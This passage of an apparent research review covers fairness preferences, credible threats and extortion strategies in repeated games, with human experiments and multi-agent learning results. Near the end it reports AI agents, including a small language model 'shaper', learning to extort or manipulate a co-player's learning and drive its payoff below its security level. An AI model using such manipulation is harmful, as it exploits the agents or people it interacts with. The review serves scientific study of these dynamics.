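In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) had already made agents compare expected future rewards instead of past ones. These agents, which were also rewarded for others' gains, collected more and shared it more equally than inequality-averse agents in both Cleanup and Harvest.

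Unequal starting positions also cause problems here. When Demir and colleagues used the envy and guilt penalties in a version of Harvest with unequal pay per apple, the low earners were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Both groups cooperated when Demir and colleagues used rescaled scores.

The penalties also depend only on what agents earn, not on how they earn it. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent therefore treats a cooperator and a free rider alike if they have earned the same. Before the rewards were compared, they scaled each agent's reward by an estimate of how much that agent had affected its surroundings. This raised the total reward by 54% in Cleanup and 39% in Harvest compared with ordinary inequality aversion.

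Mohamed et al. and Demir et al. gave all the agents in a group the same kind of social reward, so their experiments provide little evidence about how such agents would fare against selfish ones.

### How much envy and guilt people have

Fehr and Schmidt based their weights for people mainly on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. A share s is worth s − a(1 − 2s) to an envious responder, who therefore rejects anything below a/(1 + 2a). Someone with a = 0.5 holds out for a quarter and someone with a = 1 for a third. (The same stubbornness can protect an agent against extortion in a repeated game.) To match the offers and rejections in earlier experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed these shares of the population:

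| Envy weight a | Share of people | Guilt weight g | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 30% |
| 1 | 30% | 0.6 | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | | |

With these weights, no two strangers would cooperate in a single round of the main Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the 40% with g = 0.6 have enough guilt, and even without envy they would cooperate only if they thought the other player would do so with probability above 0.56. Real people cooperate more than this. In the experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 23% cooperated when the payoffs were 7, 3, 2 and 1, although mutual cooperation then requires a guilt weight of at least 2/3. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that randomness in people's choices may explain much of the behaviour their model misses in similar games.

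*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates from 40 articles. The average weight is 0.467 for envy (95% interval 0.302 to 0.642) and 0.331 for guilt (0.266 to 0.396). The guilt average is almost exactly the 1/3 needed to make mutual cooperation stable in the main Prisoner's Dilemma, so small differences in method determine whether it is above or below that threshold. After a correction for publication bias, the averages are 0.340 for envy and 0.400 for guilt. A person with those weights would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if sufficiently confident that the other player would too, and would be slightly more trusting in the Stag Hunt than a selfish player.

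Estimates of both weights vary widely between studies. Nunnari and Pozzi cite a review of four studies in which the average envy weight ranged from 0.31 to 1.89 and the average guilt weight from −0.27 to 0.80, and they see no consensus on plausible values. About 40% of the envy estimates in their own collection were zero or negative, meaning that people did not mind being behind or even liked it.

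According to Knowledge (XXG)'s encyclopedia entry *Inequity aversion*, Binmore and Shaked object that Fehr and Schmidt chose the 1999 distribution of weights without formally estimating it, and assumed without support from the data that the most envious people are also the most guilt-prone. They add that a model with free weights will always fit at least as well as pure self-interest if researchers can choose the weights after seeing the data. Fehr and Schmidt published a reply, and they had already described their test of the weights as "rather crude" in the original paper. The meta-analysis supports the critics on the link between the two weights, since it found a correlation between envy and guilt that was indistinguishable from zero. Envy was the larger of the two in only about 40% of the pairs.

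The basic idea has held up better than the particular numbers. In a game from *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026), one player decides whether to trust another, who then decides whether to share. Sharing fell from 44.1% to 20.3% when the trusting player started with twice as much money, as inequality aversion predicts.

But people respond to more than the final payoffs. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews how merit, luck and equality of opportunity change preferences about who gets what. Intentions seem to matter too. Fehr and Schmidt describe an ultimatum experiment by Blount in which people demanded more from a proposer who had chosen the offer than from one whose offer came from a random device. An agent with fixed weights for envy and guilt cannot make that distinction, so it values a round the same whether its partner defected while exploring or set out to exploit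 it.

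## Whether a caring agent can credibly threaten to stop cooperating

When two players meet repeatedly, each can protect itself by making its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. This works on a selfish opponent only if the player would stop cooperating, and an agent that cares about its opponent may not want to. Game theorists call a threat credible if carrying it out is in the player's interest when the time comes.

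### Threats between selfish players

The simplest threat is the grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it and have the same discount factor γ. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − γ). A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good if

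R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, that is, if γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the main Prisoner's Dilemma, the discount factor γ must be at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2. One can also read γ as the probability of another round, so two selfish players can cooperate if they have at least an even chance of meeting again.

A selfish player can credibly threaten to stop cooperating because, against endless defection, it earns 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) describes grim trigger as the most severe punishment. This holds in the main game because grim trigger limits the defector to its security payoff of 2.

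### Kindness weakens the temptation and then the threat

Now suppose both players have a kindness weight of w. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 3w to each of them, exploiting the other is worth 4 + w, and mutual defection is worth 2 + 2w. The same comparison as before gives

γ ≥ (1 − 2w)/(2 − w).

With w = 0.2 this is 0.6/1.8 = 1/3, so a little kindness lets less patient players cooperate. It makes exploiting the other player less attractive, and the threat still works because a player with a weight below 1/2 still defects against a defector.

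Above w = 1/2, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so the threat to stop cooperating is no longer credible. This doesn't hurt two equally kind players in the main game, because their temptation to defect ends at the same weight.

With other payoffs, the temptation can outlast the threat. Alger and Weibull derived the general condition for two equally altruistic players,

γ ≥ [T − R − w(R − S)] / [T − P − w(P − S)],

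which applies only while they are willing to punish. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 it becomes (2 − 3w)/(4 − w). The required discount factor falls from 1/2 at w = 0 to 1/3 at w = 1/4. But for any weight between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the players are.

Players with weights in this range would still exploit a cooperator, but they would rather cooperate with a defector than punish it. Two selfish players with a discount factor of 0.6 could cooperate in this game by threatening to stop cooperating if the other defects, but two moderately kind players could not. Above w = 2/3, players no longer want to exploit a cooperator, so they cooperate without any threat.

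This gap appears whenever greed exceeds fear. With payoffs 5, 4, 2 and 0, fear is larger, so the order reverses. The temptation ends at w = 1/4, and the threat stays credible up to w = 2/3.

*Homo moralis*, which gives weight k to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, has a similar problem. By Alger and Weibull's formulas, with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a moralist is willing to punish only if k is at most 1/3, but it is tempted to defect until k reaches 1/2. Between those values its threat to punish isn't credible, which contradicts their statement that two sufficiently patient moralists can always sustain cooperation when greed exceeds fear. This range is narrower than the one for altruists, but it exists in the same games.

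### When players can cooperate by degrees

*Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) introduced the argument that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they "may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals".

In their example, which Alger and Weibull reconstruct, each of two players has its own good, decides how much to keep, and gives the rest to the other. Each player's payoff depends on the share it keeps multiplied by the share it receives. In the numerical version, the payoff is the fourth root of that product. Both do best if each keeps half, which gives them 0.71 each.

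Without an agreement, selfish players keep as much as the rules allow, 99%, and get about 0.32 each. Players with an altruism weight of 1/9 keep only 90% and get about 0.55, so they lose less than half as much as selfish players when an agreement collapses. Altruism also reduces the temptation to cheat, but not by enough to offset this smaller loss. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from about 0.25 to about 0.33 by Alger and Weibull's formula, although their text puts the increase at 40%. According to Bernheim and Stark, it keeps rising with more altruism. Only full altruists, who value the other player's payoff as much as their own, can cooperate without any patience.

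Slight kindness made cooperation easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma but harder in the sharing game because the Prisoner's Dilemma offers only two moves. A slightly kind player there still defects when the agreement breaks down, so both players get 2, as selfish players would. In the sharing game, a slightly kind player gives a little more even after a betrayal, so even slight kindness weakens the punishment. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, describes the same two opposing effects and finds that the balance between them depends on the shape of the players' cost functions. A designer who tested a mildly kind agent only in the two-move game could easily miss the problem.

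### Guilt leaves the threat intact

Guilt lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator in the main Prisoner's Dilemma from 4 to 4 − 3g and leaves the values of the two equal outcomes unchanged. For two inequality-averse agents, cooperation under grim trigger therefore requires

γ ≥ (1 − 3g)/(2 − 3g).

With g = 0.2 this is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, and when g is 1/3 or higher the temptation is gone. The threat is credible for any envy and guilt weights, because an inequality-averse agent always prefers to defect against a defector in this game.

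The formula is the same as for kindness, with w replaced by g/(1 − g), the kindness weight equivalent to g. The two designs differ only when the agent has fallen behind, because a kind agent then still wants to give its opponent points. So guilt removes the temptation to defect but leaves the agent able to credibly threaten to stop cooperating, whereas strong kindness makes that threat empty.

The table shows the discount factor that grim trigger requires when both players have the same preference.

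| Both players' preference | Main Prisoner's Dilemma | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kindness weight 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Kindness weight 0.6 | No threat needed | Tempted, with no credible threat |
| Guilt weight 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Guilt weight 0.5 | No threat needed | No threat needed |

Duffy and Muñoz-García (*Patience or Fairness?*, 2012) analysed inequality aversion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that fairness works as a "substitute" for patience. They suggest that some of the cooperation in laboratory experiments may come from fairness and patience together. Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi point out in *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* that earlier work mostly attributes cooperation to strategic self-interest.

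Duffy and Muñoz-García also found that players can cooperate under a wider range of conditions if they know each other's preferences. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* shows why, using uncertainty about patience instead of fairness. In its example, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3, but a player more patient than that may still defect in the first round if it thinks its opponent is probably less patient.

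### When only one player cares

These preferences lower the required patience only if both players have them. A selfish opponent in the main game still needs a discount factor of 1/2, however kind or guilty the agent is, because the agent's preferences do not change what the opponent earns by defecting. The agent can affect the opponent's decision only through its later moves.

A kindness weight below 1/2 therefore makes no difference to a selfish opponent in the main game. The agent can still use grim trigger, and the opponent will cooperate if it is patient enough and understands the threat. If the weight is above 1/2, the threat is not credible, and the opponent can exploit the agent forever if the agent follows its preferences from round to round.

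With guilt, this does not happen at any weight. If a selfish opponent defects, the inequality-averse agent earns 1 in that round and can then return to its security payoff of 2 by defecting. However, a credible threat does not guarantee cooperation. Tennant and colleagues' selfish learner defected even against Tit for Tat.

Guilt can also leave an agent open to deception when both players know which round is the last. *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2013) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds in which one player doesn't know whether the other cares about fairness. A selfish player cooperates at first to pass as fair, so the uninformed player cooperates to the end, and the selfish player defects in the final round. With the main game's payoffs and ten rounds, the victim would average 2.8 and the deceiver 3.1, so the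 deception would cause a small gap but no shortfall.

### Punishments other than permanent defection

The results for kind players look better if the players can use punishments other than grim trigger, the only one Alger and Weibull consider. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and w = 1/2, mutual defection is not an equilibrium of a single round, but one player defecting while the other cooperates is. Two kind players can therefore agree that whoever defects first must cooperate from then on while the victim defects.

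Both players would follow this rule, because the offender prefers cooperating with a defector (2.5) to defecting back (1.5), and the victim prefers defecting (5) to cooperating (4.5). The first defection is worth 5 once and 2.5 in every later round, against 4.5 per round for continued cooperation, so it brings no gain if γ is at least 0.2. Two selfish players in this game need a γ of at least 0.5, so kindness makes cooperation easier to sustain as long as the players can tell who defected first.

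The two players can sustain cooperation even without assigning blame. Hashidate shows that players with weights between the two thresholds can also settle on cooperating with some probability. At w = 1/2 that probability is 2/3, which gives each player a value of about 3.83 per round. The threat to fall back on cooperating only with this probability deters defection if γ is at least 3/7 (about 0.43), which is still lower than selfish players need.

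Neither arrangement works against a selfish opponent, because it would not agree to be exploited as a penance and has no reason to randomise. A kind agent can still threaten it with temporary punishment. Suppose the total-payoff agent is playing the main Prisoner's Dilemma, and any defection leads to two rounds of mutual defection, after which both players cooperate again. If the agent cooperates too early, the two rounds start over.

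With a discount factor γ of 0.90, the selfish opponent prefers to cooperate, because three rounds of cooperation are worth 3 + 2.70 + 2.43 = 8.13, while one defection followed by two rounds of punishment is worth 4 + 1.80 + 1.62 = 7.42. When the time comes to punish, the total-payoff agent values the next three rounds at 4, 4 and 6 if it punishes, and at 5, 4 and 4 if it relents at once. Punishing therefore gives up 1 now to gain 2 two rounds later, which is worthwhile if 2γ² ≥ 1, or γ is at least about 0.71.

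Even an agent that values both players' points equally can credibly threaten to punish, because it expects punishment to restore cooperation. It has no such reason to defect permanently. Such punishment applies what game theorists call a simple penal code, a plan that fixes in advance what follows each player's deviation, including a failure to punish. In *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime*, Mailath, Nocke and White (2015) credit Abreu with using such codes in the 1980s to characterise the possible equilibria of repeated simultaneous-move games.

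This reply has limits. Once a defection has happened, both players would be better off skipping the punishment, so they have a reason to renegotiate. The learners in the 2023 study could not have represented the strategy, because they remembered only one round and could not tell the first round of punishment from the second. An agent with the fixed kindness reward can never make such a threat, because it gets 5 for cooperating whether or not the opponent cooperates later.

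Milder punishments also work if the agent commits itself to them. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) studies strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, in games without discounting. Its results cover the main Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating always lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other's by 2. Suppose an agent always returns cooperation and forgives a fraction f of defections. Against it, a constant defector earns 2 + 2f per round and a constant cooperator earns 3, so the defector earns no more than the cooperator as long as the agent forgives at most half of defections. The limit for the duty agent is about 44% at a discount factor of 0.90.

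These are Nash equilibria, in which neither player gains by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. The definition does not require the agent to want to retaliate after an actual defection. If a designer commits the agent to a fixed policy, credibility does not matter, because a selfish opponent faces the same consequences whatever the agent values. But if the agent keeps learning or reconsiders each move, credibility does matter, since a strongly kind agent may learn to stop retaliating.

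### Wanting to punish

An agent could also simply value retaliation, so that it needs neither commitment nor the prospect of restored cooperation. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, model people who care about others partly unconditionally and partly according to how they behave. Members of a group first choose how much to contribute to a common project, from 0 to 1, and can then pay to punish one another. Each member's weight on another's payoff is

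h + r(2e − 1),

where h is unconditional altruism, r is the strength of reciprocity, and e is what the other person contributed. A member punishes only those for whom the weight is negative. With r = 0.5 and no unconditional altruism, people must contribute at least 1/2 to escape punishment. With h = 0.25 they need to contribute only 1/4, and with h = 0.5 nobody punishes even a complete free rider.

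Over a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment. More altruism weakens the threat of punishment, so contributions fall. At higher levels, altruism itself motivates people to contribute more than this minimum, and contributions rise again. The range in which altruism lowers contributions is wider when reciprocity is stronger, because there is more punishment to weaken.

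Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which more altruistic American students spent less on punishing low contributors. Punishment fell by a modest 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of altruism. In another experiment they cite, 60% of cooperators paid to punish defectors in a game played only once, where punishment could neither change anyone's later behaviour nor narrow the gap in payoffs. *On the Credibility of Punishment in Repeated Social Dilemma Games* (Bayer, 2014) likewise found that non-strategic motives such as reciprocity are enough to make a threat of punishment credible.

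## Opponents that exploit while cooperating part of the time

Always Defect is the simplest exploiter, but against a player that defects in return, it earns only the 2 points per round of mutual defection. An opponent can do better by cooperating just often enough that retaliation is not worthwhile. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered "extortion" strategies that do this systematically. A player using one ensures that its gain over mutual defection is χ times the other player's, whatever the other player does. The extortioner chooses χ, the extortion factor. At χ = 1 the two gain equally, and at χ = 3 the extortioner gains three points for each point the other player gains.

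### How an extortioner fixes the shares

An extortioner needs to remember only one round. A memory-one strategy consists of a first move, which doesn't affect the long-run average here, and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible pair of moves in the previous round. Tit for Tat and win-stay, lose-shift are memory-one strategies whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

The table shows an extortioner with χ = 3 for the main Prisoner's Dilemma. "Gain" means a player's payoff minus the 2 points each player gets from mutual defection.

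| Last round (extortioner, victim) | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × victim's gain | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 |
| Cooperate, defect | −1 − 6 = −7 | 1 − 7/7 = 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 + 5/7 = 5/7 |
| Defect, defect | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Each entry in the last column is a seventh of the entry in the middle column, plus 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated. The result is a stingy version of Tit for Tat that cooperates five times in seven after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects.

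This fixes the shares because the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so its changes must average zero over a long game. The expected change after each round is a seventh of the number in the middle column, so those numbers must also average zero. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the victim's.

This argument holds however the victim plays. Press and Dyson proved the result with a determinant that the extortioner can set to zero, which is why researchers call such strategies "zero-determinant." They also proved that a longer memory gives the victim no advantage.

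### A victim that stays above its security payoff

If the victim always cooperates, this extortioner defects in 2/7 of rounds. The victim averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 1)/7 = 17/7, or about 2.43, and the extortioner averages (5 × 3 + 2 × 4)/7 = 23/7, or about 3.29. The victim therefore gains 3/7 over the mutual-defection payoff of 2, and the extortioner gains 9/7, three times as much.

The victim earns more than its security payoff of 2, so it has no shortfall, but there is a payoff gap of 0.86. The victim also earns less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation.

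Other extortion factors give these results. The last column, explained below, is the envy weight above which an inequality-averse agent refuses to cooperate.

| Extortion factor χ | Share of cooperation returned | Constant cooperator earns | Extortioner earns | Agent refuses if envy a is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Tit for Tat) | 1 | 3 | 3 | never refuses |
| 1.5 | 7/8 | 2.75 | 3.13 | 2 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 2.60 | 3.20 | 1 |
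| 3 | 5/7 | 2.43 | 3.29 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 7/11 | 2.27 | 3.36 | 1/4 |

Raising χ from 2 to 5 gives the extortioner only 0.16 more points per round but cuts the victim's gain by more than half. The extortioner cannot average more than 3.5 points per round in this game, however high χ is.

In the Stag Hunt, a selfish player can extort its opponent but has no reason to. An extortioner with χ = 3 could earn at most 4.45 per round, less than the 5 it would get from mutual cooperation.

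### Which designs accept

A selfish player should accept. Cooperating loses it 1 point now but raises the chance that the extortioner cooperates next round from 0 to 5/7. That increase is worth 10/7 points, or 1.29 after discounting at γ = 0.90. At that discount factor, cooperation would remain worthwhile up to χ = 13. Press and Dyson used payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and χ = 5 to simulate a victim that adjusted its strategy in small steps to raise its score. In all ten runs they show, the victim ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59 points to the extortioner's 3.94.

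The selfish learner in the 2023 study might not learn to cooperate even part of the time. It defected against Tit for Tat, which rewards each act of cooperation with 1.8 points after discounting, so it could easily fail to learn from a reward of only 1.29 points.

A kind agent has even more reason to cooperate with an extortioner, since it also values the extortioner's gain. But an opponent doesn't need extortion to exploit a strongly kind agent, because Always Defect earns 4 per round against it, more than any extortioner can. Extortion is therefore mainly a danger to agents that retaliate.

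For an inequality-averse agent, which loses a points of value for every point it is behind, the decision is unusually simple. Whatever it does, its average payoff is 2 + u for some gain u, and the extortioner's is 2 + χu. All the available outcomes lie on one line, along which the agent is behind by (χ − 1)u. It values each outcome at

2 + u − a(χ − 1)u = 2 + u[1 − a(χ − 1)].

If a is below 1/(χ − 1), which is 1/2 at χ = 3, more cooperation is always better for the agent. Above that threshold, the agent does best by defecting in every round and gaining nothing. The guilt weight does not matter, because the agent is never ahead on average.

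An equality agent refuses to cooperate at any χ above 1. Against the extortioner above, always cooperating gives it an average reward of 0.83, less than the 1 it gets from mutual defection.

If the duty agent tosses a coin after each defection, it earns 2.33 and the extortioner earns exactly 3. The next table compares these responses to the extortioner with χ = 3.

| Agent's behaviour | Agent earns | Extortioner earns |
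|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates (kindness, total payoff, patient selfish player) | 2.43 | 3.29 |
| Returns cooperation, forgives half of defections (duty) | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Returns cooperation, forgives a fifth of defections | 2.20 | 2.60 |
| Always defects (equality, envy weight above 1/2) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Tit for Tat also ends up with 2 points. Each unreturned act of cooperation leads to more defection, until both players defect for good.

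### When refusing pays

Refusing loses the agent 0.43 points per round and the extortioner 1.29, or three points for each one the agent loses. If the extortioner's strategy is fixed, the agent gets nothing in return for its loss. Press and Dyson imagine an extortioner who has set her strategy and "gone to lunch", and conclude that resisting her is futile.

When the extortioner can adapt, Press and Dyson compare the interaction to the ultimatum game. An agent with a = 1 rejects anything above χ = 2, so an extortioner that started at χ = 3 could raise its earnings from 2 to nearly 3.2 by demanding less. If refusal led to full mutual cooperation, the agent would earn 0.57 points per round more than by giving in. It would earn more overall once the cooperation had lasted three-quarters as long as the refusal.

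Envy therefore limits how high a χ people will accept, which can make extortion hardly worth attempting. Suppose an extortioner meets people with the envy weights that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, and that those who refuse always defect. It does best by setting χ just below 2, which only the most envious 10% would refuse. It would then average about 3.08 per round, barely above the 3 it could earn by being fair. With χ just below 3, 40% would refuse and its average would fall to 2.77.

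### People who refused at their own expense

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this with 60 first-year biology students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without being told that the opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 cents. Two programs were extortioners, with χ = 3 and χ = 1.5. The other two were "generous", meaning that they bore the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. Against all four, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

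The extortioners earned more than the students they played but less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner averaged 19.2 cents per round, about half of what it would have earned from a student who always cooperated, while the two generous programs averaged 23.5 and 23.7. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortioners and 67.7% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

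These numbers fit the envy model fairly well. Cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents per round and the stronger extortioner 2.9 cents. That ratio is 2.6, compared with 3 in theory. Fehr and Schmidt's weights predict that between 26% and 42% of people would refuse these two extortioners, depending on how people exactly at the threshold choose. But only 30 people faced extortioners, so the agreement could be luck.

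The students may also have needed more time to learn that cooperating would raise their scores. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ran the stronger extortioner and the stronger generous program against 256 students. They varied whether the students knew they were facing a computer and whether they played 60 or 500 rounds. When students knew they were facing a computer and played 500 rounds, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26 (on the scale 5, 3, 1, 0). Students cooperated about equally with both, at 68% and 65%. In the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13, above the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation.

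Neither change was enough alone. When students did not know they were playing a computer, the generous program earned more even over 500 rounds. When they knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same.

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalysed the 2014 data and favour the fairness explanation. By the last three rounds, students cooperated 85.4% of the time with the strongly generous program and 33.3% with the strong extortioner. Simulated selfish learners learned to cooperate with both, whereas learners that cared about fairness and efficiency cooperated less with the extortioner, as the students did. McAvoy and colleagues add that this difference in cooperation disappears when people know they face a computer. But Wang and colleagues found that it disappeared only in the 500-round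 games, which suggests that slow learning also contributed.

Refusing to cooperate works less well against an extortioner who mainly wants to finish ahead, because it only lowers the extortioner's points. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), students played 49 rounds against each other. In some games, a player could earn a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of their partner. Some players in these games behaved like extortioners and did not relent when their partners defected in protest. From the rounds themselves, they earned less than the generous players did in games without a bonus, and extortion was profitable only because of the bonus.

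D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts destroyed cooperation. Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace a partner, and 13 of these 29 players behaved as extortioners. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the other players with this power averaged 22.1.

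### Strategies that make greed unprofitable

An agent can resist extortion without refusing outright. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reversed Press and Dyson's setup by fixing the victim's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner's payoff falls whenever it raises χ. Against such a strategy, a selfish extortioner does best by lowering χ toward 1, where both players earn the same.

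They found several classes of such strategies, including one that contains the generous strategies of the 2014 experiment. An example in the main Prisoner's Dilemma is an agent that always returns cooperation and forgives a fifth of defections. Against this agent, an extortioner earns 2.60 with χ = 3, 2.67 with χ = 2, and almost 3 as χ approaches 1. The agent earns 2.20 while the extortioner keeps χ at 3, so it loses 0.23 points per round by resisting, about half as much as it would lose by refusing altogether.

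The extortioner's incentive to change χ depends on how much the agent forgives. If the agent forgives exactly half of defections, the extortioner earns 3 at any χ and has no reason to change it. If the agent forgives more than half, the extortioner earns more by raising χ. The duty reward permits all of these behaviours, so a duty agent may or may not be unbending.

Win-stay, lose-shift is not unbending in this game, because an extortioner gains by demanding more from it. The extortioner earns 2.47 with χ = 3 but only 2.33 as χ approaches 1. Chen and Fu show that win-stay, lose-shift becomes unbending, and even outscores the extortioner, when T + S is less than 2P. That condition fails in the main game, where T + S is 5 and 2P is 4.

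Chen and Fu also simulated opponents that could learn any strategy based on the agent's last move, including Always Defect. Unbending strategies of the generous class led these learners to full cooperation from every starting point. Against some strategies of another class, learners that started out uncooperative ended up always defecting.

The agent has to hold out for this to work. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, one unbending strategy that Chen and Fu studied earns 1.5 against an extortioner with χ = 2, which earns 2.0. Until the extortioner adapts, the agent also earns far less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Chen and Fu acknowledge that people may give up too soon and may find it hard to tell that they are being extorted. A program can check for extortion more easily, and *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019)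 presents a method that detected extortionate strategies in a large library of programs for the game.

### Learning agents that discover extortion

Agents can learn extortion through training. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents on the effects of their behaviour over several consecutive games, while a selfish learner updated its strategy between games. The payoffs were those of the main Prisoner's Dilemma minus 2. The trained agents learned to extort the selfish learner much as Press and Dyson described, even when they began by always defecting.

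When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative, because each had learned to play in a way that leads the other to cooperate more. A group made up only of such agents from the start remained stuck in mutual defection. Cooperation emerged when the group also included selfish learners, which gave the other agents an incentive to learn extortion first.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same sequence in agents that adapt to their opponent within a single game of 100 rounds. They first trained an agent against random memory-one strategies until it could quickly work out the best response to each. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. Two such extortioners then moved toward cooperation when trained together. The first agent was easy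 to extort because it quickly found the best response to its opponent, and the best response to an extortioner is to give in.

A learning victim can also do much worse than Press and Dyson's victim. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection gives each player 1. One copy was a selfish learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the "shaper", updated only after every five games, so it could learn how its moves affected the first copy's learning. After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 per round and the selfish learner 0.10, which is 0.90 below its security payoff of 1. No memory-one extortioner could push a victim below 1 in the long run in this game, because the extortioner would have to fall below 1 too. The shaper cooperated enough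 during training to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly withdrew its cooperation. By then, the learner probably tried defecting too rarely to discover that it would raise its payoff.

The shaper's reward determined whether it used this influence to exploit its opponent. When it was rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs, the shaper itself was at risk of being exploited, because the game's equilibrium shifted to the shaper cooperating while its opponent defected. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, both players cooperated in every run, and the selfish learner earned 2.86.

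## Combining fairness with other goals

Rewarding an agent only for equality protects it from a selfish learner but makes it indifferent to how much anyone earns, while rewarding it only for kindness or the total payoff leaves it open to exploitation. An obvious remedy is to reward equality and one of the other two goals together. How well this works depends a lot on whether the weights on the goals are fixed or change with the circumstances.

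### A fixed mixture of equality and kindness

Tennant and colleagues tried a fixed mixture in their 2023 study, on the grounds that a virtuous person has more than one virtue. They scaled the kindness reward down from 5 to 1, to match the maximum of the equality reward, and gave the agent

β × equality reward + (1 − β) × kindness reward.

At β = 0 the agent is purely kind, and at β = 1 it cares only about equality. The mixed reward is the same in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

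| Agent's move, opponent's move | Mixed reward | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 − 0.6β | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.4β | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Defect, defect | β | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the agent gets 0.7 for cooperating with a defector and 0.5 for defecting back, so it cooperates. It therefore behaved like a purely kind agent, and the selfish learner exploited it in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

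The agent defects against a sure defector only if β > 1 − 0.6β, that is, if β is above 1/1.6 = 0.625. Between 0.625 and 1, the mixture looks better on paper than either of its ingredients. The agent defects against defectors and cooperates with cooperators, and it also values mutual cooperation (1) above mutual defection (β), which the pure equality agent does not. (In the Volunteer's Dilemma the threshold is 0.7, and crossing it harms the agent, as pure equality does.)

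The experiments were less encouraging. Tennant and colleagues found that only weights above 0.8 steered the agent away from being exploited, and that it then behaved essentially like a pure equality agent. But they show results only for weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. As the threshold predicts, the agent keeps cooperating at 0.6 and below, so theory and experiment differ only at 0.8. The only weight shown above that is 1, which is the equality agent itself, so a weight of 0.9 might still do better.

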